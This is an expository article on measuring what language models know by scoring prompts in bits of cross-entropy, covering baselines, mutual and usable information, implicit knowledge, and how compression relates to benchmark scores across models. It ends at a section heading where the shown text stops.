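# Scoring Prompts by Cross-Entropy to Find Out What Language Models Know

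## What it means to score a prompt in bits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so it can measure how much more likely a text is after one prompt than after another. That difference, in bits, is a score for the first prompt, and it is much easier to compute than to interpret. Researchers use such scores to compare models, choose and improve prompts, detect memorized passages, and build games for models to play. Many hope to find information that a model holds but does not show when a user asks for it in the ordinary way.

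### From tokens to a code length

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits raw text into tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of a vocabulary between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

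Developers pretrain a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, often billions of them, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues documents, and nothing in that training makes it answer questions. To make a chat model, developers train it further to follow instructions, which is called fine-tuning. A prompt is the text before the point where prediction begins. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, treat a prompt as just an initial string and a chatbot's answer as a random continuation of it.

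The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, the text has probability 1/64. These products soon become too small to handle, so researchers take logarithms. A token with probability p scores −log₂ p bits, which is 0 when p is 1 and rises by one bit each time p halves. The three tokens score 1, 2 and 3 bits, and their sum, 6 bits, is the text's cross-entropy, informally called its "surprise". Textbooks use the term "cross-entropy" only for the average of this quantity over many texts from one source, but work on prompts also uses it for single texts.

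Cross-entropy is also the approximate length of a text after compression with a method called arithmetic coding. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a language model. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the last interval equals the probability of the text, 1/64 in the example, and writing down a number inside it takes about six binary digits. A recipient with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the entire text, regardless of its length.

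Adding up the logarithms gives the compressed length directly, without running the compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) notes that minimizing a model's loss during training also minimizes the compressed size of the files it could encode. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the recipient also needs the model, so a strict count would include the bits that describe its parameters. Those bits cancel out when two prompts are compared on the same model.

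A model can have a low cross-entropy on a text because the model is good or because the text is easy to predict. Mazor and colleagues split the average cross-entropy of texts from a source into the entropy of the source, which is the lowest average any model can reach, and a divergence that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Any decent model has a low cross-entropy on weather bulletins, while even the best model has a high one on lottery numbers. A low cross-entropy also doesn't mean that a text is true. Aboulalaâ stresses that the training objective has no term that refers to the world, so a high probability indicates that a sentence is typical, and a popular misquotation may take fewer bits than the accurate wording.

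### Bits saved: the baseline and the unit

Let x be a fixed target text. The cross-entropy reduction that a prompt brings is

log₂ P(x | prompt) − log₂ P(x | baseline)

where the baseline is another piece of text, possibly empty, that takes the prompt's place. To compute it, a researcher runs the model over the prompt followed by x and reads off the probability of each token of x, always given the correct tokens before it. This is teacher forcing. Whatever the model would have written on its own does not enter the calculation. The researcher then repeats the run with the baseline and subtracts.

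The score does not count the bits needed to encode the prompt itself because, in coding terms, the sender and recipient both have the prompt before transmission starts. Hongler and Emil notice a consequence of this in their "reverse prompt" game, where a player looks for the prompt that minimizes the bits needed to encode a given text. Repeating some of the text's rare tokens in the prompt can be a winning move.

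A prompt's score depends on the baseline it is measured against. In *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) score a hint as the log-probability of a reference solution given the problem and the hint, minus its log-probability given the problem alone. Because the baseline is the problem alone, the score measures only what the hint adds. With an empty context as the baseline, it would also include what the problem statement contributes. A reduction in bits therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its baseline, but the difference between two prompts' reductions can, as long as both use the same baseline.

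Researchers report bits as a total, per token, per character or per byte (a unit of computer storage that holds one ordinary English letter). Training software usually gives the loss per token in nats, which use natural logarithms. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts this loss to bits per token by dividing by ln 2, then to bits per byte by multiplying by the number of tokens per byte. For text that averages four bytes per token, a loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.9 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per byte. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, use the same calculation with characters instead of bytes, because models with different vocabularies differ in both bits per token and tokens per character.

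The choice of unit can change how large an improvement looks. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares a new way of building a tokenizer with the standard one. With the new tokenizer, perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on test text falls from 323.7 to 283.9, a 12% improvement. In bits per token, the same change is only about 2.3%, because perplexity magnifies small differences in loss. The new tokenizer also splits the text into slightly more tokens, each easier to predict, and in bits per character the improvement is only 0.9%.

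Papers disagree about how far dividing by bytes solves the problem. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers because the byte count is a property of the raw text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) objects that untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary, should then all get the same score, but they do not. For these models, a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and on English web text their product, bits per byte, is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. So part of the difference between two models' scores can come from their tokenizers. The measure fails more plainly across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that Khmer characters typically take three bytes each while Latin letters take one, so the same total bits for the same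 content gives fewer bits per byte in Khmer. It recommends comparing total bits on texts with the same meaning.

Most of this trouble disappears when one model scores two prompts on the same target, because the tokenizer and byte count are the same in both runs. It returns when someone compares or averages scores across different targets. For example, a prompt that saves 8 bits on a four-byte answer saves 2 bits per byte, while one that saves 40 bits on a 400-byte paragraph saves only 0.1 bits per byte, so the second prompt does better in total bits but worse per byte.

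### Eight bits saved and no correct answer

Suppose the target is the year a certain bridge opened, and the year is a single token. After a neutral opening sentence, the model assigns the right year a probability of 1/1024. After the question "In what year did the bridge open?", with the bridge's name filled in, the probability is 1/4. The cross-entropy has fallen by 8 bits, from 10 to 2, which means the right answer is 256 times as likely. But the model now assigns a higher probability, 1/2, to a wrong year, and 1/8 to each of two others.

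What a user sees depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the simplest version, greedy decoding, in which the program repeatedly appends the most probable next token to the context. In the example, greedy decoding produces the wrong year every time, so task accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is zero. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would not detect the 8 bits.

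The two measures diverge because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right answer, while selection depends on the margin between the right answer and its strongest rival. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) defines this margin as the score of the right token minus the score of that rival. A second prompt that gave the right year a probability of 0.45 and the rival 0.40 would reduce cross-entropy by less than one further bit but move accuracy from zero to one. A prompt that raised the probability of the right year from one in a million to one in a thousand would reduce cross-entropy by about 10 bits without changing any answer.

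When answers are several tokens long, greedy decoding can miss even the most probable one. Suppose the right answer begins with a token of probability 0.4, and the rest follows with certainty. Another first token has probability 0.6 but leads to three answers, each with probability 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the second token and produces an answer half as probable as the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this as one reason not to infer what a model knows from a single generated answer.

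In this example, cross-entropy picked up a change that accuracy missed, but the change need not have been in the model's knowledge of the bridge. Schaeffer and Koyejo divide the bits for a correct answer into three parts: the bits for responding with one of the candidate answers at all (format), for choosing the right candidate (decision) and for the exact wording (rendering). Let the four years be the candidates, and suppose that before the question they had a total probability of 1/256, shared equally. The right year then took 8 bits of format and 2 bits of decision. After the question, the four years have all the probability, so format takes no bits, while decision still takes 2, the same as a blind guess among four. The whole 8-bit drop came from narrowing the output to these four years. Under other assumptions about the starting probabilities, some or all of the drop would be in decision.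 The total is the same either way, so only the split shows which part fell.

### Three senses of "the model knows it"

In the everyday sense, a model knows something if it gives the answer when asked, so the model in the example does not know when the bridge opened. Hongler and colleagues call this explicit knowledge, meaning what a model can reliably provide by generating a continuation. Standard benchmarks measure roughly that. However, it depends on the decoding procedure as well as on the model, and the concept hardly applies to raw pretrained models, which may continue a question with more questions. Fine-tuning can also hide an answer, as when a chat model refuses a question that its pretrained version would have answered.

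Another sense of knowledge includes whatever someone could compute from the model's output probabilities. Hongler and Emil call this implicit knowledge and argue that it extends well beyond explicit knowledge. In this sense, the model has some information about the bridge if its probabilities favor the right year over comparable wrong ones. The result still depends on the computation. Gekhman and colleagues score a question by the share of pairs in which a correct answer outranks an incorrect one. The right year beats two of its three rivals, which gives 2/3, although its decision cost is no better than a blind guess. A cruder test samples answers at random. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measures accuracy by greedy decoding but credits a model with latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 random samples is right. If the right year has a probability of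 1/4, fifty samples would almost certainly include it. At 1/1024, they would include it only about one time in twenty, so sampling can miss unlikely answers that direct scoring can still measure.

The last sense concerns the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes its output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier on these activations. For 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. However, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) notes that the gap between internal states and output is near zero on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC.

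Scoring prompts by cross-entropy belongs to the middle sense, which makes it hard to tell why a prompt saves bits on a target text. The saving could come from the model's knowledge, the prompt, or the predictability of the text. If the prompt names the bridge without giving a date, and the right year becomes more probable relative to other plausible years, the model has probably supplied something from its training. If the prompt mentions a plaque on the bridge that reads 1931, the model only needs to copy the year. If the prompt only indicates that a year comes next, any model that has seen enough dates will save bits on any year from about the right period, including a wrong one.

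Prompts often supply part of the answer and rely on the model to know the rest. "It opened the year after the great flood" reduces the bits needed to predict the year only if the model can date the flood. A prompt that gives the year in a cipher the model cannot read contains the answer but produces no reduction. Theorists therefore work with V-information, the information that a given class of predictors can extract from an input. A single reduction of 8 bits is compatible with any of these explanations except the cipher. Choosing among them takes at least one more measurement, such as scoring a false year after the same prompt, or putting the same question to a model whose training text never mentioned the bridge.

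## Theory: what a drop in cross-entropy can and cannot show

### Pointwise mutual information

A prompt's score, the difference between two log-probabilities, has the same form as an older quantity, pointwise mutual information. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, traces it to Robert Fano's 1961 work on information theory and to Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks, who used it in 1990 to measure how strongly particular words go together. For a prompt t and a target text x it is

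log₂ [ P(x | t) / P(x) ]

If "bridge" is 16 times as likely after "suspension" as it is in general, the pair scores 4 bits. A score of zero means t doesn't change the probability of x, and a negative score means t makes x less likely.

In information theory, all these probabilities come from one joint distribution, and P(x) is the probability of x averaged over everything that could precede it. This makes the score symmetric, so t gives as much information about x as x gives about t. The score's average over all pairs is Shannon's mutual information, which is never negative. Scoring a prompt with a language model replaces P(x) with the model's probability for x after a baseline prompt. The algebra stays the same, but the score may not be symmetric and its average can be negative.

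Suppose that prompts and targets come in pairs from some source. Splitting each cross-entropy into entropy and divergence, as Mazor and colleagues do, shows that the average saving equals

mutual information + baseline shortfall − prompted shortfall

where a shortfall is the number of bits by which the model's predictions are worse than the best possible ones. Now put the words "Here is a recipe:" in front of a thousand different recipes. A prompt that never changes has no information about which recipe comes next, so the mutual information is zero. The prompt may still save 15 bits on every recipe, because without it the model did not expect a recipe at all. In that case, the whole saving comes from the poor baseline.

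Pass gives the score a second meaning, from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print it, and K(x | t) is the same length when the program has t as input. The difference K(x) − K(x | t) is the number of bits that t saves in describing x. Since these quantities can't be computed in general, Pass replaces the universal computer with the language model itself. A program is now a string of bits that replaces the model's random choices and forces it to write x. As with arithmetic coding, the shortest such program is less than 2 bits longer than the cross-entropy of x. A prompt that saves 30 bits of cross-entropy therefore shortens the description of x by between 28 and 32 bits, for a recipient who has both the model and the prompt.

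This is exact, but only for the string that the researcher chose as the target. In Pass's example, the target is a random sequence of tokens and the prompt contains the same sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random sequence of 100 tokens takes about 1,660 bits to encode, and the prompt saves nearly all of them. Someone could also append a random string to a real mathematical proof and put the string in the prompt, which would then score highly without contributing to the mathematics. Pass recommends scoring a standard form of the result, such as a checker's verdict, when one exists. Otherwise, a model could reword the target first, which might remove irrelevant padding, but Pass leaves testing this to future work.

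### Information that a given reader can use

Shannon's mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. If we encrypt the text of film reviews that are each labelled positive or negative, the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the labels as the plain text had, because decryption recovers every review exactly. But a program that can't break the cipher can only guess the labels.

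Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a predictive family V, which is the set of models that the reader may use. The V-entropy of Y, written H_V(Y), is the lowest average cross-entropy that any model in V can reach on Y without seeing X. The conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest that any model in V can reach when it does see X. V-information is the difference:

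I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the V-entropy of the labels is 1 bit. Suppose the best classifier in V has an average cross-entropy of 0.2 bits per label on the plain reviews. The plain text then has 0.8 bits of V-information about the label, while the encrypted text has about zero. Decrypting the text restores the 0.8 bits, even though no computation on the text can increase its Shannon mutual information with the label. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. When V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

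V-information also depends on direction. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a reader with limited computing power may be able to predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. A language model's scores can show the same asymmetry. Including two large primes in the prompt can make their product easy to predict, while including the product may barely help the model predict the primes.

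Real readers also differ in what information they can use. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They trained a language model to predict from each listing whether an AI agent would select the product. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT had 0.143 bits more usable information about the agent's decision, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, the information people could use hardly changed.

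V-information is never negative because Xu and colleagues require V to include models that ignore the input. If some model in V makes a certain prediction when given X, V must also contain a model that makes the same prediction for every input and for no input. The best model with access to X therefore does at least as well as the best one without it. Most neural networks meet the requirement if the researcher can retrain all their parameters, since training can set the weights on the input to zero.

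### Why the value for one example can be negative

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model, g′, to predict labels from inputs, and a second copy, g, to predict labels from an empty string, so that g learns only how common each label is. For an input x with the correct label y, pointwise V-information is

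PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Its average over the data is the V-information, just as the average of pointwise mutual information is Shannon's mutual information. The average can't be negative, but the value for a single example can, because training chooses g′ for its average performance and some examples go against the general pattern. In one dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Wash you!" is labeled ungrammatical and has a value of −4.6 bits. The model that read the sentence gave this label about 1/25 of the probability that the model with no input gave it.

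Wrong labels in the data are another cause, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found several among the lowest-scoring examples. The value can also be negative when the model's answer is right. If g gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and g′ gives it 0.7, the value is −0.36 bits, but both models choose the right label.

Their experiments also show that usable information, measured in bits, can change before accuracy does. They trained four models on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass through the training data, usable information on new examples was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had slipped only slightly from its peak. The models assigned less probability to the right labels long before they began to choose wrong ones. However, usable information need not come from the part of the input that interests the researcher. In a popular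 dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that the model could use.

Scoring prompts usually involves one fixed model and no training, so the "family" has only one member. That model may not ignore a bad prompt, so even the average saving can be negative. Fine-tuning two copies would bring the measurement closer to V-information, but Frey and Ethayarajh note that with large language models, training isn't guaranteed to find the best member of the family. Each fine-tuned copy therefore gives only an upper limit on the entropy it is used to estimate, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low.

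Even a correct and useful hint can get a negative score. Pass tested a small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, on twelve grade-school mathematics problems. The hint was the first step of the reference solution. Pass stops the model's reasoning after each possible number of tokens and adds the cross-entropy of the right answer at that point to the logarithm of the compute used so far. The lowest total is the result for that run. The hint's score is the median result of 64 runs without it minus the median result of 64 runs with it. A score of b bits means that reproducing the answer without the hint typically takes 2^b times as much compute.

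In six of the twelve problems, the hint, a correct step, had a positive value, and this held for lucky and unlucky runs as well as for the median. But in five of these six, the hint made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer at once. It helped only because the model then needed less reasoning to reach a good answer. In the other six problems, the hint's effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. These results show that an immediate rise in cross-entropy doesn't prove a hint useless for a model that reasons first, though twelve problems and one small model are too few to show how common such reversals are.

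### Does implicit knowledge deserve the name?

Hongler and Emil claim more broadly that a model's implicit knowledge, computed from its probabilities, goes far beyond the explicit knowledge in its answers. Their 2025 definition sets no limit on the computation, while the 2026 version by Hongler and colleagues limits both kinds of knowledge to a fixed amount of computation. Explicit knowledge is always part of implicit knowledge, since sampling an answer is an algorithm that uses the probabilities.

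Hongler and colleagues use the log-probability of a text to show that the implicit part is larger. Models generally can't state this number when asked. A user could estimate it by sampling continuations and counting how often the text appears, but if the text has probability P, seeing it even once takes about 1/P samples. For a text of 50 bits, that is 2^50, or about a million billion, whereas scoring the text directly takes a single pass through the model.

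The argument holds for someone who samples whole continuations, but a user who can choose where the model starts needs far fewer samples. Suppose the 50 bits are spread evenly over ten tokens. The user can give the model the correct text up to each token and sample only the next one. Each correct token then turns up about once in 32 samples, so seeing all ten takes about 320 samples, and a few thousand give a rough estimate of the total. Sampling is still impractical for single tokens of very low probability. Direct access to the probabilities is therefore a big advantage for rare tokens and a convenience for most others.

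The thesis is more interesting when the probabilities answer a real question, such as whether a statement is true. For this, Hongler and colleagues propose the true/false difference, which is the log-probability of a statement after the words "The following statement is true" minus its log-probability after the same words with "false". If the difference is positive, the statement counts as true. Both terms score the same words, so the predictability of the wording largely cancels out, which a single cross-entropy can't achieve. The difference then reflects how strongly the model associates the statement with each introduction, so a false claim that most writers present as true would probably still count as true. Hongler and colleagues suggest averaging over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording, and they accept that one can also simply ask the model. Reading the probabilities directly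 adds a measure of how certain the model is.

Their other main example is the value of a hint, measured as the number of bits it saves on a reference solution. This doesn't require the model to explain why the hint helps, and they consider such explanations unreliable as measurements. But someone must already have the solution to score it. A good result shows that the model can connect the hint with the solution. It doesn't show whether the model could have found the solution by itself.

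Hongler and Emil (2025) go much further. They informally define implicit knowledge as everything that can be inferred from what the model currently knows. They say that a model that can only tell legal chess moves from illegal ones implicitly knows perfect chess play, because an algorithm could use the model to explore every possible continuation and pick the best move. By the same reasoning, a model that recognizes valid proofs would implicitly know every theorem that has a proof. In ordinary usage, however, a person who has just learned the rules of chess doesn't know how to play perfectly, even though the rules determine perfect play. Hongler and Emil themselves call the space of implicit questions "absurdly large" and advise against pursuing some of them, such as reversing cryptographic functions.

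The computing budget of 2026 rules out perfect chess, since the search would never finish in time, but any reasonable budget allows a program that looks up capital cities in a built-in table and never uses the model. Read literally, the definition would credit the model with knowing every capital in the table. This problem can be detected by running the same program with a different model, such as one that gives all tokens equal probability. The table works as well as before, so its answers are not evidence of what the model knows. In the chess example, a short list of rules could replace the model without any loss of playing strength, and nearly all the computation is in the search. But the true/false difference would be zero for every statement if all tokens were equally probable. "Knowledge" is a reasonable word for a result like this, where the program is short and simple and the answer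 depends on the model.

### The limit set by the prompt's own cost

A prompt can contain answers just as a program can, so it is useful to know how many bits the prompt itself takes. Let t be a prompt of n tokens, and let P(t) be the probability that the model would write t by itself. The probability that it writes t and then x is P(t)P(x | t). Adding this up over all possible prefixes t′ of n tokens gives the probability that x follows a prefix of that length:

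P(x) = Σ P(t′) P(x | t′) ≥ P(t) P(x | t)

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log₂ P(x | t) − log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ P(t)

A prompt can't lower the target's cross-entropy by more than the prompt's own cross-entropy. If the prompt's cross-entropy is 12 bits, the drop is at most 12 bits, no matter how much the model has learned about the target.

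The limit applies when P(x) is the probability of x averaged over all prefixes of n tokens, with each prefix weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^50 prefixes of ten tokens, so nobody computes this average exactly. Researchers usually compare with an empty or neutral prompt, and a drop measured that way can exceed the limit. Suppose the target is the single token "bridge" in lower case. Documents almost never begin with it, so its cross-entropy after an empty prompt is 20 bits. After "The" it is only 10 bits, and "The" itself has a cross-entropy of 4 bits as an opening word. The drop is therefore 10 bits, which is more than the prompt's own 4 bits. Measured against the average over all one-token prefixes, the drop could not be more than 4 bits, since "The" alone brings the average probability of "bridge" up to at least 2^−14.

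Pass mentions a more extreme case, in which a one-token prompt makes a long output hundreds of bits more likely. This can happen if the model has learned to produce a specific text after a trigger. A large saving from a prompt that takes few bits to encode is a sign that the text came mostly from the model, but only if the baseline was fair. The "bridge" prompt also takes few bits and gives a large saving, but that saving shows only that documents seldom start in the middle of a sentence.

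The derivation works for any other set of weights on the prompts, as long as the same weights determine both the average and the number of bits assigned to each prompt. If a researcher tries 1,000 prompts and weights them equally, each is assigned log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The probability under the best prompt can't exceed the average over all 1,000 by more than those 10 bits. A soft prompt, which consists of freely adjustable numbers instead of tokens, has no P(t), so the derivation gives no limit until someone decides how to count the bits in those numbers.

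### Counting the prompt and the text together

Suppose a text takes 80 bits to encode alone and 50 bits after a prompt, and the prompt itself takes 40 bits. The prompt saves 30 bits if the recipient already has it. Otherwise the prompt has to be sent too, and the complete description of the text takes 40 + 50 = 90 bits, which is 10 more than sending the text alone.

Statisticians have used this kind of accounting for a long time to choose between explanations of data. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes it with a sender and a receiver. Sending the examples E takes −log₂ P(E | h) bits if the receiver already knows the hypothesis h. Otherwise, the sender must also transmit h, and the total is

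−log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

This is a two-part description, and the principle of minimum description length says to prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the length of the hypothesis a complexity penalty, because a more complicated hypothesis must save more bits on the data to make up for its length. A prompt corresponds to the hypothesis, but the standard score leaves out the penalty. Some training games include part of it. In one variant of the reverse-prompt game, Hongler and colleagues subtract half of the prompt's own cross-entropy from the player's reward. The 40-bit prompt would still score above zero in that variant, because it saves 30 bits and the penalty is 20.

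The limit set by the prompt's code length also means that the two-part total can never be lower than the code length of x under the averaged baseline. The sender uses bits to specify one particular prompt, even though other prompts might have done nearly as well. So if a prompt and its target together take fewer bits than the target alone, the target's probability after the empty prompt must be lower than its average over prefixes. This happens with "The bridge", where the prompt and target together take 14 bits and the target alone takes 20. The same limit holds for Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, so K(x) − K(x | t) is at most about K(t).

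Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, defines the complexity of a text as the lowest total cross-entropy of any prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. The measure uses cross-entropy because counting tokens would treat common and rare words alike. "The kings and queens of England" is a low-complexity prompt for a long list of names, since the model supplies the list from memory. Pointing to one sequence in a large encyclopedia of number sequences takes almost 20 bits, so even a text the model only has to recall can have nonzero complexity. If the model would continue a sequence correctly with no prompt, the continuation has zero complexity.

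Nobody can try every prompt, so Hernández-Orallo had a language model suggest compact ones and kept whichever working prompt had the lowest cross-entropy. The results are therefore upper limits on the true minimum. A test based on them had twelve models continue sequences such as lists of countries or numbers. On 51 sequences, models tended to do worse when the lowest cross-entropy found was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The cross-entropy of the visible part of the sequence, which requires no search for prompts, gave −0.68, so the search made a fairly modest improvement.

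The bit counts also depended on the model used to compute them. A 14-billion-parameter model produced the right continuation, with or without a hint, for 51 of the 71 sequences that had a single reasonable continuation by its measurements. A smaller model from the same family did so for 32 of its 76, and many hints that worked for the larger model failed for the smaller one. If a prompt takes few bits to encode and produces a long, exact text, that is good evidence that the rest of the information came from the particular model tested.

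### Structure and randomness for a limited reader

Even a complete count of the bits doesn't separate what a reader could learn from what is unpredictable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the two-part description to separate them. It considers all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and picks the one with the smallest sum of program length and average cross-entropy of the data. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reader with this much time can find. The remaining average cross-entropy is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a reader.

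Data can have high time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, or the reverse. A list of random passwords has high time-bounded entropy, but its epiplexity is close to zero because a very short program describes it about as well as anything can. A simple repeating pattern is low in both. Working computer code has more structure, and a model that learns to predict it may pick up patterns that are useful elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and that a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure helps with any particular task.

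Finzi and colleagues' result on pseudorandom text is especially relevant to prompts. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a 128-bit seed produces a 10,000-bit text. The text has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, a reader with limited time needs about 10,000 bits to describe the text and finds almost no structure in it.

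If we put the seed in the prompt of a model that can run the generator, the text's cross-entropy falls to almost zero, so a 128-bit prompt has saved about 10,000 bits. The limit set by the prompt's length in bits still holds for the averaged baseline, under which the text's cross-entropy would be about 128 bits, but no reader with limited time can compute that average. So even with a sensible baseline, a prompt can save far more bits than it contains. Here the model contributed the ability to run a short program, so the number of bits saved is a poor guide to how much the model knows.

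Finzi and colleagues also define both quantities for a reader who already has some other text or a trained model. For readers with limited time, subtracting the value for the first text from the value for two texts together doesn't generally give the value for the second given the first, though it would in Shannon's theory. We therefore can't simply add up or reverse results for separate prompts.

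For scoring individual prompts, epiplexity is so far more useful as a conceptual distinction between structure and randomness than as a measurement. It normally applies to whole datasets, and the simplest estimate uses the area under a model's loss curve during training, a method related to prequential coding. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that the existing estimates don't naturally give a low-compute signal for each small batch of training data. Comparing two prompts on one fixed target takes only two passes through a model, but the result is still a single number that mixes structure and randomness.

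## Comparisons across models: compression and benchmark scores

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the model. In compression-based evaluation, they score the same large body of text with many models and rank the models that need fewer bits higher. These scores are easier to interpret than prompt scores because no prompt supplies part of the answer and the entropy of the text is the same for every model. Apart from small tokenizer effects, any difference in bits comes from the models. The open question is whether the models that need fewer bits are also the ones that answer questions correctly.

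### Thirty-one models near one line

Huang and colleagues set out the usual procedure in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They first collected text that the models had probably never seen, because a model can compress memorized text well without being good at anything else. Their collection had 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of Python code and 101 million of mathematics papers, all from June to October 2023, the newest material available at the time.

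They then computed each model's bits per character on each type of text. Models differ in how much preceding text they can read at once, and more context makes the next token easier to predict. Huang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same window of 1,900 tokens, which was long enough for all the benchmark questions. Cutting a long document into separate windows would make the first tokens of each piece look too surprising because they would have little text before them, so they used overlapping windows, each starting 512 tokens after the last. About 3 million characters were enough for a stable result.

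Finally, the study compared bits per character with benchmark scores for 31 public models on 12 benchmarks in three domains: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. Across all domains, average bits per character and average benchmark score had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would put every model exactly on a falling straight line. The correlations were −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. A straight line predicted a model's overall average score to within about 3 percentage points.

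A shared scoring method can't explain this agreement, because the correlations are just as strong on benchmarks that don't score answers by probability. In eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models write their own answers. One of these is TriviaQA, which requires the exact answer to a trivia question and has a correlation of −0.951. In the other four, the evaluation program computes the probability of each answer option and picks the most probable one. HellaSwag, where the options are possible endings for a passage, has a correlation of −0.881.

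Guo and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion from much less data. They measured how well five models compress 10,000 Wikipedia passages and took the models' accuracy scores on three tasks from other papers. On every task, the models that compressed better were also more accurate. But each task included only two or three of the models, so the rankings would all agree by chance about one time in 24. The models had also very likely seen Wikipedia text in training.

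### Where the relation weakens

Compression correlates most strongly with benchmark scores when the compressed text matches the ability being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, the correlation was much weaker. Even a small mismatch weakened it. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had a correlation of −0.890 with compression of web pages and −0.930 with compression of textbooks.

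Contamination can distort either measure, because a model compresses text too well if it has trained on that text and scores too high on benchmark questions it has already seen. A memorization test suggested that the Qwen models had trained on questions from two mathematics benchmarks, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation. Qwen-72B and Llemma-34B needed almost the same number of bits per character on the mathematics papers (0.415 and 0.416), but their average benchmark scores were 58.1 and 42.3. The correlation of −0.953 therefore excludes some of the models that fit worst. The Qwen case also shows a use for compression, since a benchmark score far above the one predicted from bits per character is a reason to look for contamination.

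A high correlation across models of very different quality can also hide cases where the two measures rank similar models differently. Llama-2-13B compresses the web text better than Mistral-7B, at 0.581 bits per character against 0.605, but Mistral has the higher knowledge average, 57.1 against 55.7. Among the six general-purpose models with more than 50 billion parameters, the correlation in the published figures is only about −0.3. Their averages are within about 2 points of each other, so much of the disagreement may be noise in the benchmarks. Still, people picking a model often have to choose between candidates this close.

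Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They suspected that format was distorting the scores, since pretrained models often write placeholders such as "todo" or answer in a form that the grading program can't read. They gave each model a short extra round of training on 4,995 examples in the right format. On one benchmark, this cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

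They then measured bits per character on code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, and tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was −0.956. On an exponential curve like this, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so a strong model gains more points than a weak one. A short stretch of the curve looks straight, which is how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result.

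Some choices favored this strong fit. The team picked the logarithm because it fitted better than a straight line, and the extra training examples imitated the format of one of the benchmarks. The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average, especially for code repair, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python. Xuyang and colleagues consider the fit too loose to calculate a model's score from its bits.

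### Bits per byte during development

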